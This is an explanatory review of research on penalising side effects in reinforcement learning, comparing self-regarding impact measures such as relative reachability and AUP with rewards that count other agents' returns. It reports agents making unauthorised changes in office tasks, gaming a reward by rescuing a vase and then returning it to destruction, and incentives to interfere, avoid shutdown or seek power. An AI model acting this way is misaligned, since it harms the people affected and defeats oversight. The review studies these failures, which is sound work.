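# Side-effect avoidance: preserving an agent's own future options versus counting other agents' future returns

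## What a side effect is, and two ways to measure its cost

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number the designer assigns to outcomes. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task did not require. Designers usually base the reward on the task and little else, so the agent loses no reward by damaging other things. Researchers have proposed to correct this with an auxiliary reward, a second term added to the task reward. One family of proposals computes this term from what the agent itself could still do in the environment after the task. Another computes it from how well people or other machines could do there.

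*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer. More training would not help, since breaking the vase is the best behaviour for that reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) covers side effects of this kind, which would still occur even if an oracle gave the designer a perfect solution for the reward as written.

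### Why a list of forbidden effects falls short

Subtracting reward for breaking the vase works for the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can identify and penalise every such disruption. If the reward covers only one aspect of a large environment, the agent has no reason to avoid disrupting the rest, and it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

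Lindner and colleagues explain the difficulty by splitting the ideal reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should behave in its environment whatever the task. Designers build the agent for the task, so they can foresee most of what matters to it. The environment part is much harder to get right because it has to cover everything else that might go wrong. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) relate this to the frame problem of classical AI, the problem of specifying everything that an action does not change. They observe that in practice designers patch the reward each time they see an undesirable effect, which does not prevent effects that nobody has foreseen or observed.

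A general remedy may be possible. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so a penalty term that discourages it might transfer between tasks. Amodei and colleagues add that side effects are probably harmful on average, because they disturb an arrangement that may already reflect what people want.

Recent language models can also complete a task while changing things they should have left alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It listed the changes the user had authorised for each task and counted any other change as collateral damage. For instance, a model that had to answer a customer's email might also add a comment to a linked internal ticket. Over 2,211 runs, the models reached the goal 89.2% of the time and made unauthorised changes 15.2% of the time. Of the runs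 that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

Ambiguous requests account for much of the total. On those tasks, any change the model made before asking for clarification counted as unauthorised. On the 156 tasks with a clear instruction, the share of successful runs with an unauthorised change drops to 4.1%.

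The benchmark lists permitted effects instead of forbidden ones. This is feasible for 201 prepared tasks and three office tools, but much less feasible for a robot in a house. The benchmark also measures only whether a change went beyond the user's permission, not how much harm it did. An auxiliary reward has to provide an estimate of the harm that a computer can calculate even for effects nobody has listed.

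### The vase in numbers

Work on auxiliary rewards uses the vocabulary of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The definitions here follow *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018). At each step, the environment is in some state, and the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. A terminal state ends the task, and the agent stays there and receives no further reward.

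Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the far side of the room and 0 on every earlier move. The straight path takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the detour takes four and leaves it intact. The state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, a reward on the third move is multiplied by γ². With γ = 0.9, the straight path is worth 0.9 and the detour is worth 0.9³, or 0.729.

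Such a discounted total is a return. The value function of a policy assigns to each state *s* the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

V(s) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the first move from *s*, R₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The starting state therefore has value 0.9 under the policy of going straight and 0.729 under the policy of going round, and going straight is optimal. The terminal state has value 0, as terminal states always do, and it has that value whether the vase is standing or lies in pieces. The condition of the room at the end has no influence on anything the robot maximises.

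We now add an auxiliary reward of −β, which the robot receives on arrival if the vase is broken. The straight path is then worth 0.9 × (1 − β), and the detour's value doesn't change.

| Path | Moves | Vase at the end | Return with β = 0 | Return with β = 0.1 | Return with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Detour | 4 | intact | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |

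A penalty of 0.1 makes breaking the vase less rewarding but doesn't change the robot's behaviour. The best policy switches to the detour once β exceeds 0.19.

β also has an upper limit. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) pairs the vase example with one in which an agent must make an omelette. The robot can cross the room without breaking the vase, but the agent has to break eggs to make the omelette. If the omelette brings a reward of 1 and breaking the eggs brings a penalty of β, the omelette is still worth making as long as β is below 1. Any β between 0.19 and 1 therefore spares the vase and still gets the omelette made. A flat ban on irreversible changes would instead rule out the omelette, however large the reward.

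In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested an auxiliary reward on a small grid with a vase on the shortest route. They gave it the largest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward. The agent without the auxiliary reward broke the vase in every episode, while the agent with an exactly computed auxiliary reward never broke it.

### A loss of ability to whom?

The β in the table is still a patch of the old kind, because someone had to name the vase. A general term needs another way to decide how much to penalise a change. One could penalise the distance between the present state and the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the result may depend heavily on how the designer describes states. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

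Later proposals mostly measure the loss of ability instead. A broken vase matters because it can no longer hold flowers. We can measure that loss with a value function by comparing the return available for the task of putting flowers in the vase when the vase is whole and when it is broken. In the earlier of their two papers, Krakovna and colleagues gave such measures a common form, a weighted sum of differences in value between the actual state and a comparison state. The sum runs over "some sources of value", which doesn't specify whose value to include.

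Amodei and colleagues had already written that avoiding side effects can be seen as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for harms that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. They wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) makes a related point with a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are running late and little to anyone else. If that is right, a broken vase may matter a great deal to its owner and not at all to a robot that never handles flowers, so any measure of lost ability has to specify whose ability it means.

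Krakovna and colleagues focus on the future abilities of the agent being trained. In their view, side effects matter because people may later want that agent to do other tasks in the same environment. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the remark about externalities and defines negative side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents.

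Each answer yields a formula. A self-regarding term is a weighted sum of the acting agent's own value functions:

A(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + … + wₙVₙ(s)

Here *s* is the state in which the acting agent leaves the environment. V₁(s) is the best return that this same agent could get from *s* on a first possible future task, V₂(s) the best it could get on a second, and the weights can be the probabilities of those tasks. An other-regarding term is the same sum over other agents' value functions:

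B(s) = w₁U₁(s) + w₂U₂(s) + … + wₘUₘ(s)

U₁(s) is the return that another agent can expect from *s*, given that agent's goals and way of acting. The weights can represent how probable each value function is, or how much the designer wants each agent to count.

In the simplest arrangement, the acting agent receives its task reward plus β times A(s), or β times B(s), when it finishes. The terminal state has no value for the current task, but the V's and U's cover what happens after that task ends, so the condition of the room affects the agent's total reward. In the published versions, Krakovna and colleagues also give the agent a share of their term at each step before the end, and Alamdari and colleagues set the weights with what they call caring coefficients.

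### A shared kitchen

Alamdari and colleagues illustrate their setting with university students who share a kitchen. A later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), makes the acting agent a robot chef in a dormitory where students cook after it. The robot should clean up, leave some milk if others may need it, and avoid cross-contaminating ingredients, because some students have severe allergies.

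In the milk example, suppose the next dish will be either porridge, which needs milk, or toast, which does not. A dish is worth 0.9 to a cook who can make it and 0 to one who cannot. If the robot is equally likely to have to make either dish, the self-regarding term is 0.9 when it leaves milk and 0.45 when it uses the last of it, a loss of 0.45. If three in four students want porridge and each student counts equally, the other-regarding term falls from 0.9 to 0.225, a loss of 0.675. Both terms discourage finishing the milk, but with the same β the other-regarding term discourages it more. A robot whose gain from finishing the milk falls between the two penalties would finish it under the self-regarding term and leave some under the other-regarding term.

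In the 2022 setting, the students, or next agents, act only after the robot reaches a terminal state. They follow fixed policies, and the robot cannot control them or offer them incentives. Their behaviour therefore affects the calculation only through the U's. Alamdari and colleagues do not require a student to find the kitchen exactly as the robot left it, because a value function can average over the conditions that might arise in between.

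When others are in the kitchen while the robot is cooking, the next state depends on their actions as well as the robot's. A term evaluated only at the end would miss a student's hour-long wait for the stove if the stove was free again when the robot left. The robot can also interfere with what someone is doing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test of this, set in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the robot crosses the room on its own errand. Once the person has eaten the sushi, no future task can involve it, so a reward for keeping future tasks possible can give the robot an incentive to take the dish off the belt.

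## The case for preserving the agent's own options

A broken vase matters only if someone will use the room again. Krakovna and colleagues consider what the agent itself may have to do there later, and model its work as the current task followed by an unknown future one. Nobody resets the environment between the tasks, so the future task starts from the state the agent left.

The designer then only has to decide which future tasks are possible, instead of defining a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues make the simplest choice, in which the future task is to reach a particular state of the environment and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

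### From random goals to a reward

For each state *s* that the agent reaches, the algorithm computes an auxiliary reward in five steps:

1. Draw a goal state at random. The future task pays 1 for reaching it and 0 for anything else.
2. Simulate an agent that starts from *s* and takes the best route to the goal. If the route takes *n* steps, the task is worth γⁿ. If no route exists, it is worth 0.
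3. Repeat this for other goals and take the average.
4. Multiply the average by β, the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. If *s* does not end the current task, multiply by 1 − γ as well.
5. Add the result to the task reward.

The factor 1 − γ in the fourth step comes from treating the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. At each step, the current task therefore ends with probability 1 − γ, and the future task begins from the agent's current state.

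Krakovna and colleagues expect goals with a reward of 1 or 0 to be enough to represent what people will want, because a complicated task often breaks down into simple ones. For example, an agent that has left each of two vases intact can also do a task that needs both.

Suppose the robot and the vase are in a room with two rows of three squares. The robot must get from the left end of the bottom row to the right end, and the vase stands on the square between. As before, the straight path takes two moves and the detour, here through the top row, takes four. The room has eleven possible states, five with the vase whole, since the robot can be on any square except the vase's, and six with it broken. With γ = 0.9, the two possible endings compare as follows.

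| Where the robot ends | Total value of the 5 goals with a whole vase | Total value of the 6 goals with a broken vase | Average over all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side, vase whole | 4.10 | 4.79 | 0.81 |
| Far side, vase broken | 0 | 5.15 | 0.47 |

Most of the goals require a broken vase, so the calculation has no built-in bias toward whole ones. The ending with the vase intact still scores higher, because the robot can break the vase later but cannot mend a broken one.

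If we also count the smaller amounts the robot collects on the way, the detour is better once β exceeds about 0.5. If β exceeds about 28, the robot gives up the reward for crossing the room and stops in the middle of the top row, where more goals are close by.

Discounting also penalizes damage that can be repaired. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna pointed out that if the agent could mend the vase, it could still reach the states with a whole vase, but it would lose some reward because reaching them would take longer. If mending took ten steps, for example, each goal that requires a whole vase would be worth about a third as much as if the vase were still whole.

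### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

The reward described so far also falls when something other than the agent uses up an option, as when a person eats the sushi, which gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reference state. Suppose the agent is in state *s* after ten steps. The algorithm runs the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, for ten steps from the starting state to get the reference state *s′*. It then draws a goal and simulates two agents heading for it, one from *s* and one from *s′*. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the task gives a reward only when both are there.

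If the goal is *n* steps from *s* and *n′* steps from *s′*, the slower of the two agents determines the value, which is γ raised to the larger of *n* and *n′*. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome, this is the minimum of two values:

V(s, s′) = min(V(s), V(s′))

An agent therefore gets no reward for a goal that would have been out of reach anyway, and no extra reward for bringing a goal closer than it would have been. In deterministic environments, this provably removes the incentive to interfere.

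The formula is closely related to relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues had proposed in their 2018 paper. Relative reachability compares how easily the agent can reach each state from *s* and from *s′*, and it counts only the losses:

penalty = average over goals of max(0, V(s′) − V(s))

For any one goal, the loss equals V(s′) minus the smaller of the two values. The agent's actions don't affect V(s′), so maximising the minimum and minimising the loss lead to the same behaviour. In our room, the reference robot waits at the starting square, where the average value is 0.81. Taking the minimum for each goal and then averaging gives 0.76 after the detour and 0.44 after the straight path, so the relative reachability penalties are 0.05 and 0.37. The detour still has a small penalty because states on the robot's starting side are now further away.

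On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said the original formula had been appealing but somewhat ad hoc, and that she was reassured when reasoning from future tasks led back to it.

Krakovna and colleagues assume that the designer supplies the baseline policy the method needs. This policy should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or useful. For an agent in a grid, the default can be to stay where it is. Krakovna conceded in the interview that "doing nothing" is much less well defined in the real world, and that this could be an obstacle to using such measures there.

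### Why rewarding reversibility is not enough

An older and simpler idea is to reward the agent for being able to return to the starting state. This is the future-task reward with the starting state as its only goal, and it works in the room with the vase. The robot can walk back if it took the detour, but once it has broken the vase it can never restore the starting state.

A reversibility reward stops working as soon as the task requires an irreversible step. When an agent making an omelette breaks the first egg, the reward drops to 0 and can't fall any further, so the agent loses no more of it by setting the kitchen on fire. An average over many goals still distinguishes the broken egg from the fire, because breaking the egg rules out only goals that involve that egg, while the fire rules out nearly everything one might do in the kitchen.

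Krakovna and colleagues tested this in two kinds of small grid, besides the one with the vase:

- In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path the agent pushes it down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer path the agent pushes it to the right, and could push it back later. Even then the agent would end up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state on either path.
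- In Soko-coin, a variant of the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to collect two or three coins with as many boxes in the way. It gets to the coins faster if it pushes boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. Coins vanish when the agent picks them up, so the task itself is irreversible.

All the agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates the return from each action by trial and error. For the future-task reward, the agents averaged over a sample of ten goals. An exact version computed the value of each goal, and a network version estimated it with a small neural network that took a starting state and a goal state as input. Training lasted 50,000 episodes in Vase and Box. In Soko-coin it lasted a million episodes for the exact version and 100,000 for the network version. The figures below are the average number of side effects per episode over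 the last 1,000 episodes.

| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

With the reversibility reward, the agent avoided breaking the vase, but the reward made no difference in the other environments. With the exact future-task reward, the agent avoided every side effect in the three environments where that reward could be run. Adding a reference state did not change these results, because only the agent causes changes in these grids.

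The network is the version that could be used in larger environments, but it did less well than the exact agents. In Vase, the agent with the network caused 12% as many side effects as the agent without an auxiliary reward, and in the larger Soko-coin grid it caused 35% as many. The task standard was also easier, because the researchers accepted 90% of the full task reward from this agent but required all of it from the exact agents. Krakovna and colleagues say only that the network shows "some promise" for scaling up.

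### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a similar penalty for a different reason. Designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it only after the agent misbehaves. The correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed something that the correct reward depends on. For example, a badly chosen reward might lead a factory robot to break expensive equipment, which correcting the reward would not repair. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward function, even though nobody has specified it yet.

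Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them. The formula uses Q-values. The Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and from then on did whatever was best for that goal. We write ∅ for the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total change in Q-values compared with doing nothing:

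Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

The agent then receives the task reward R(s, a) minus a scaled penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing. Dividing by it turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could otherwise achieve. The designer chooses λ, which has the same role as β.

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, with Q-values of 10, 6 and 4 if it does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner changes them to 5, 6 and 3. The absolute changes add up to 6. Dividing by 20, the sum of the original Q-values, gives 0.3, and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives a penalty of 0.20. Pushing the crate aside changes the Q-values to 9.5, 6 and 4.5, so the changes add up to 1 and the penalty is only 0.03. The total change includes the 0.5 gain on the third goal, which has become easier. Turner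 and colleagues include gains so that an agent is also penalized for avoiding being switched off.

Relative reachability is a special case of this scheme, in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one state and only losses count. AUP can use any reward functions as goals. *Conservative Agency* uses random ones, which give each state a reward between 0 and 1. These goals carry no information about what the designers want, but Turner and colleagues expected them to work because an agent's abilities are linked. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, whatever their reason for wanting to get there. Similarly, a crate stuck in a corner affects many goals at once, probably including the correct one.

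Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small grids, with 30 random goals by default. In Options, a crate stands in the agent's way, much as in Box. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's route, and the agent can bump into them. An ordinary Q-learning agent pushed the crate into the corner and bumped into the person, while the AUP agents avoided both. They also varied the number of goals in Options and found that as few as five were enough. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, it should have taken a huge number of random goals to find one that happened to resemble "avoid side effects".

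The full version of AUP, which plans ahead with a perfect model of the environment, got the best outcome in all five grids, while relative reachability did so in three. The two methods also differed in what they compared the agent's actions with and in whether they penalized gains as well as losses, so this result does not show that random goals are better than reachable states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with their choices on those two points. AUP has a clearer advantage in computation, because it needs only one set of Q-values per goal, while relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

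The penalty weight λ has an upper limit here too. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal and receives the maximum penalty, λ. This reduces a task reward of 1 to 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

### Comparing from the start or at every step

The two groups disagree about the reference state. Krakovna and colleagues use the state the environment would be in if the agent had followed the baseline policy from the beginning. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent's current situation becomes the new starting point at every step. Each choice fails in cases that the other handles well.

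Suppose an agent has to go to the store. It opens the front door to leave, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so we want the agent to close the door behind it. Under the stepwise comparison, an agent that looks far enough ahead to foresee the broken vase is penalized for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. If the agent instead compares the outcome with what would have happened if it had never acted, the vase is intact in that case, so closing the door avoids a penalty.

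Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start fails when the task is to prevent something. In Offset, another of the AUP grids, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt towards destruction, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have been destroyed without the agent, so an agent that uses this comparison is penalized for as long as the vase survives. Agents using relative reachability or a variant of AUP with this comparison rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

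Krakovna also preferred the stepwise comparison until considering the door example. Krakovna and colleagues now argue that the task reward should handle cases like the conveyor belt. If the agent earned a reward for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than once for rescuing it, the agent would have no reason to put the vase back on the belt.

This makes the task reward hard to specify. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan raised the case of an AI that develops a cure for cancer. People who would have died go on to live and do things, and the reward function would have to count all of those consequences as part of the task, or the agent might have an incentive to undo them. Krakovna agreed that this was hard. One could reset the reference state when the agent completes its task, but Krakovna called that "a bit hacky" and left the question open. In a separate AXRP interview,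 Turner did not have a clean solution to the door example either.

A workable rule would have to separate an action's wanted consequences from its unwanted ones, and the agent's future abilities don't indicate which are which.

### SafeLife: one random goal in a large environment

The grids in *Conservative Agency* have a few dozen states at most, and in each the agent can cause one particular side effect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies AUP to SafeLife, a set of game levels with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves among the cells and can create or destroy those next to it. It earns reward for building grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The levels also contain green patterns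 that have no effect on the reward, and disturbing them is the side effect. A small disturbance can spread because every change affects the neighbouring cells.

A goal that assigns each state a random reward would not work here, because there are too many states for the agent to learn the Q-values. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent move about at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward, and they did not design it to reflect the green cells. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward, and the remaining 3.9 million learning the actual task with the AUP penalty, which the researchers gradually increased.

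The side-effect measure compares the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have developed without the agent. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects under AUP, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward under AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easier levels | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
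| Build grey cells, more green patterns nearby | 63% | lower |
| Build grey cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, though by very different amounts. The gains in reward are surprising, since a penalty gives the agent something to optimize besides its task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may happen to guide the agent's learning, but they did not establish this.

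They also tried a much simpler penalty on any difference between the current state and the starting state. In the second and third tasks, it prevented more side effects than AUP did, partly because little changes on its own in those levels, so the penalty comes close to measuring the side effects directly. However, the agent earned less task reward than with AUP. In the last task, where new cells keep appearing whatever the agent does, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

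AUP has an advantage over such a penalty because it only lightly penalizes changes that are easy to undo. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a change can affect the agent's abilities. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most *k* steps each way, then the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10. A change that the agent can reverse in one step shifts the value by at most 1, while one that takes ten steps to reverse can shift it by up to 6.5. An agent can therefore move a crate out of the way and back with little penalty.

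It is less clear why a single goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the value of most goals, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. However, when they replaced the trained network with a random formula applied to a coarse image of the level, the penalty worked well in the last task but did little in the other three. AUP also did worse with four or eight goals than with one, even though more goals should at least have done no harm and had reduced side effects in the small grids. The SafeLife results show that an uninformative goal can work in a large environment, but they don't show which goals will.

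### What the designer doesn't need to know

None of these methods requires a model of anyone besides the agent. Turner and colleagues say they neither assume nor model the presence of another agent. The Q-values in AUP and the distances in the future-task reward concern what the agent can do, and the agent can learn them from its own experience.

On AXRP, Filan asked Turner why one would measure the robot's abilities when, if the robot breaks a vase, the loss that matters would seem to be the owner's. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the answer. The designer knows which actions a robot can take, but a person's possible actions are hard to list or quantify, and Turner did not know how to deal with the problems this raises. Turner also argued that people get some protection of their own if they can still correct the robot.

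The designer still has to make some choices that depend on what people care about. Krakovna thinks it is probably impossible to build a useful impact measure that ignores human preferences. On AXRP, Krakovna described Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds unless the water was special in some way. A designer could put such knowledge into the weights on different future tasks, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these weights from human feedback.

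The description of the environment also matters, because goals defined by the position of every molecule in a room would make the agent avoid changes that no person could notice. Turner advises writing the auxiliary goals in the same terms as the task reward, which will usually refer to the kinds of objects people care about.

Another limit of AUP is that it measures only the agent's own abilities. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss distant effects of the agent's actions that don't change what the agent can do.

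### Doubts about advanced AI

Researchers hoped this work would lead to a robot that can do its job among breakable things without a list of everything it must not break. They also hoped that a penalty on impact might keep a very capable AI from doing catastrophic harm even if its designers had got its objective wrong. Krakovna explained this second hope on AXRP with a thought experiment in which an AI with the objective of making paperclips converts the whole Earth into them. One can regard the loss of the Earth as a side effect, and a general rule against large effects may be easier to write than a full account of human values.

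By 2021 Turner had become less optimistic about the second hope, and gave several reasons on AXRP, the first of which was competition. If an AI came with a dial for how much impact it may have, companies would be under pressure to turn the dial up a little further than their rivals. With many companies deciding independently, one would probably turn it too far. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* had already warned that developers may cut corners on safety where AUP makes the agent worse at its task, as it did in one of the four SafeLife tasks.

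Another reason is that a penalty changes the reward, but a system trained on a reward may end up pursuing something else, which shows when its circumstances change. Researchers call this the problem of inner alignment, and a better reward does not solve it. Turner considered it the more pressing problem.

Turner also doubted the whole approach of giving a powerful AI an objective to maximise, because Turner thought very few objectives would avoid catastrophe. Turner saw the greatest danger in the AI taking power away from people, and was inclined to think that no penalty of this type would cleanly prevent it. In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes both AUP papers, Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that it offers no reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power.

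These objections leave the practical hope alone. A household robot with a competitor on the market still has to get past the vase.

### Agents built on language models

The experiments with Box, Soko-coin and SafeLife used agents that learned one game from scratch. Many current agents are language models that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of these agents by testing them after training. The paper studies training itself, using examples of tool calls rather than the penalties described here. Models trained on both good examples and examples of calls to avoid did no better than models trained on the good examples alone.

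*HarvestBench* (2026) cites relative reachability and AUP as forerunners. It tests whether language-model agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals when their task doesn't mention the animals. The agent faces the same choice as the robot in front of the vase, between a more efficient route and a harmless one. The benchmark measures the model's choice but does not add a penalty to change it.

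*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines a side effect that the earlier environments did not contain. In this benchmark, reading something can rule out a change that the agent needs to make later, and the agent can't undo this within the episode. In the gridworlds, an agent could observe the state as often as it liked without losing any options. Evaluations of tool use generally treat reading as harmless, or at worst as a wasted step.

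## The case for counting other agents' returns

A robot that borrows the only screwdriver in a house and keeps it after finishing a repair can still do anything that requires a screwdriver. A term that counts only the robot's own future options therefore gives it little reason to put the screwdriver back, even though everyone else in the house is worse off. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues use this example in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022) to argue that whether a side effect is good or bad depends on the people it affects.

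For the same reason, Alamdari and colleagues put an estimate of other agents' future returns directly into the reward of a reinforcement learner.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves that without such an addition a learner is indifferent to other people in a strict sense. Balogh's learner can bring water to thirsty people or do a task of its own. If it learns only from the reward for its own task, changing which outcomes count as harmful to the others would not change any step of its training or its final behaviour. Such a learner may spare people by coincidence, for instance because harming them would slow it down.

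### One learner, and everyone else afterwards

Alamdari and colleagues chose a setting with a single learner, whereas in multi-agent reinforcement learning several agents learn together. They think that in many real situations a robot can't make people cooperate consistently and rationally, if people cooperate at all. Their model therefore treats everyone else as part of the environment, acting after the robot and following fixed policies.

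These restrictions make the calculation possible. The other agents act afterwards, so their returns depend on the acting agent only through the state it leaves behind. Their policies are fixed, so the value of each state to them doesn't change while the acting agent learns. If students gradually learned to leave the washing-up to a considerate robot, their value functions would change during the robot's training.

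Alamdari and colleagues concede that the real world rarely proceeds in two such stages, though a household robot that works while the residents are out comes close. Some side effects also involve more than one robot. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers robots that do little or no harm on their own but cause harm together and receive a joint penalty for it. This requires working out how much each robot contributed, a problem that doesn't arise with one learner.

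Economists would also consider paying the agent to behave better. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) simulates an agent that can advance quickly and pollute heavily, advance slowly and pollute less, or take a detour that removes pollution but lowers its own return. The pollution harms a second party, but the agent values only reaching its goal quickly. The paper concludes that selfish learning can lead to an outcome that is inefficient for the two together, and that payments are necessary to correct this. Adding an other-regarding term to the agent's reward requires no payments, but only someone who controls that reward can do it.

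### The reward and its three variants

When an action *a* takes the acting agent from state *s* to state *s′*, Alamdari and colleagues give it this reward:

if s′ is not terminal: r(s, a, s′) = α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′)

if s′ is terminal: r(s, a, s′) = α₁ × r₁(s, a, s′) + γ × α₂ × F(s′)

Here r₁ is the reward for the agent's own task, and F(s′) measures how well other agents can expect to do from s′, the state the agent leaves behind. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called the caring coefficients. The agent cares only about its task when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and it ignores its task reward when α₁ = 0.

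To calculate F, the designer needs a list of possible value functions U₁, U₂ and so on, with a probability for each. The list can represent several people, or one person whose goals are uncertain, or a mixture, and the designer doesn't have to say how many people there are. Alamdari and colleagues propose three ways to turn the list into a number:

- The expected return is the average of the U(s′), weighted by their probabilities.
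- The worst-case return is the lowest U(s′) on the list, among those with a probability above 0.
- The decrease-only form compares each U(s′) with U(s₀), its value in the starting state, takes the lower of the two, and then averages as before.

For example, a robot cleans a common room in which Ana, Ben or Chloe will work next, each with equal probability. Before it leaves, it can turn up the heating without hindering its task. Ana and Ben work better in a warm room and Chloe in a cool one. Each person's return in the table is the number of pages they would write.

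| Heating | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Expected return | Worst-case return | Decrease-only form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the robot found it | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5.00 | 4 | **5.00** |
| Turned up slightly | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.33 | **5** | 4.67 |
| Turned up high | 9 | 9 | 2 | **6.67** | 2 | 3.33 |

With the expected return, the robot turns the heating up high, because Ana and Ben gain ten pages between them and Chloe loses only five. With the worst-case return, it turns the heating up slightly. In the decrease-only form, the robot gets no reward for Ana's and Ben's gains, and Chloe loses something with any change, so it leaves the heating alone.

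The first two variants can therefore lead the agent to help people as well as avoid harming them. Krakovna and colleagues' future-task reward, without a reference state or discounting, is a special case of the first variant in which every value function on the list is the acting agent's own.

The worst-case return does not depend on how likely the worst case is. If Chloe had just a 1% chance of coming in next, the robot would still turn the heating up only slightly. Alamdari and colleagues suggest this variant for avoiding rare disasters, but with it, one mistaken entry on the list can determine what the agent does.

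Alamdari and colleagues themselves point out that, under the decrease-only form, an agent can still cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it. If the robot finishes Chloe's milk and then washes her dishes, her value function may end up where it started, and the robot loses nothing. The problem is worse if one value function stands for several people. In our example, the average of the three students' returns is 5 at the start and rises whenever the robot turns up the heating. A decrease-only form computed from that average is 5 in all three rows, so Chloe's loss no longer counts.

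### Different weights for different agents

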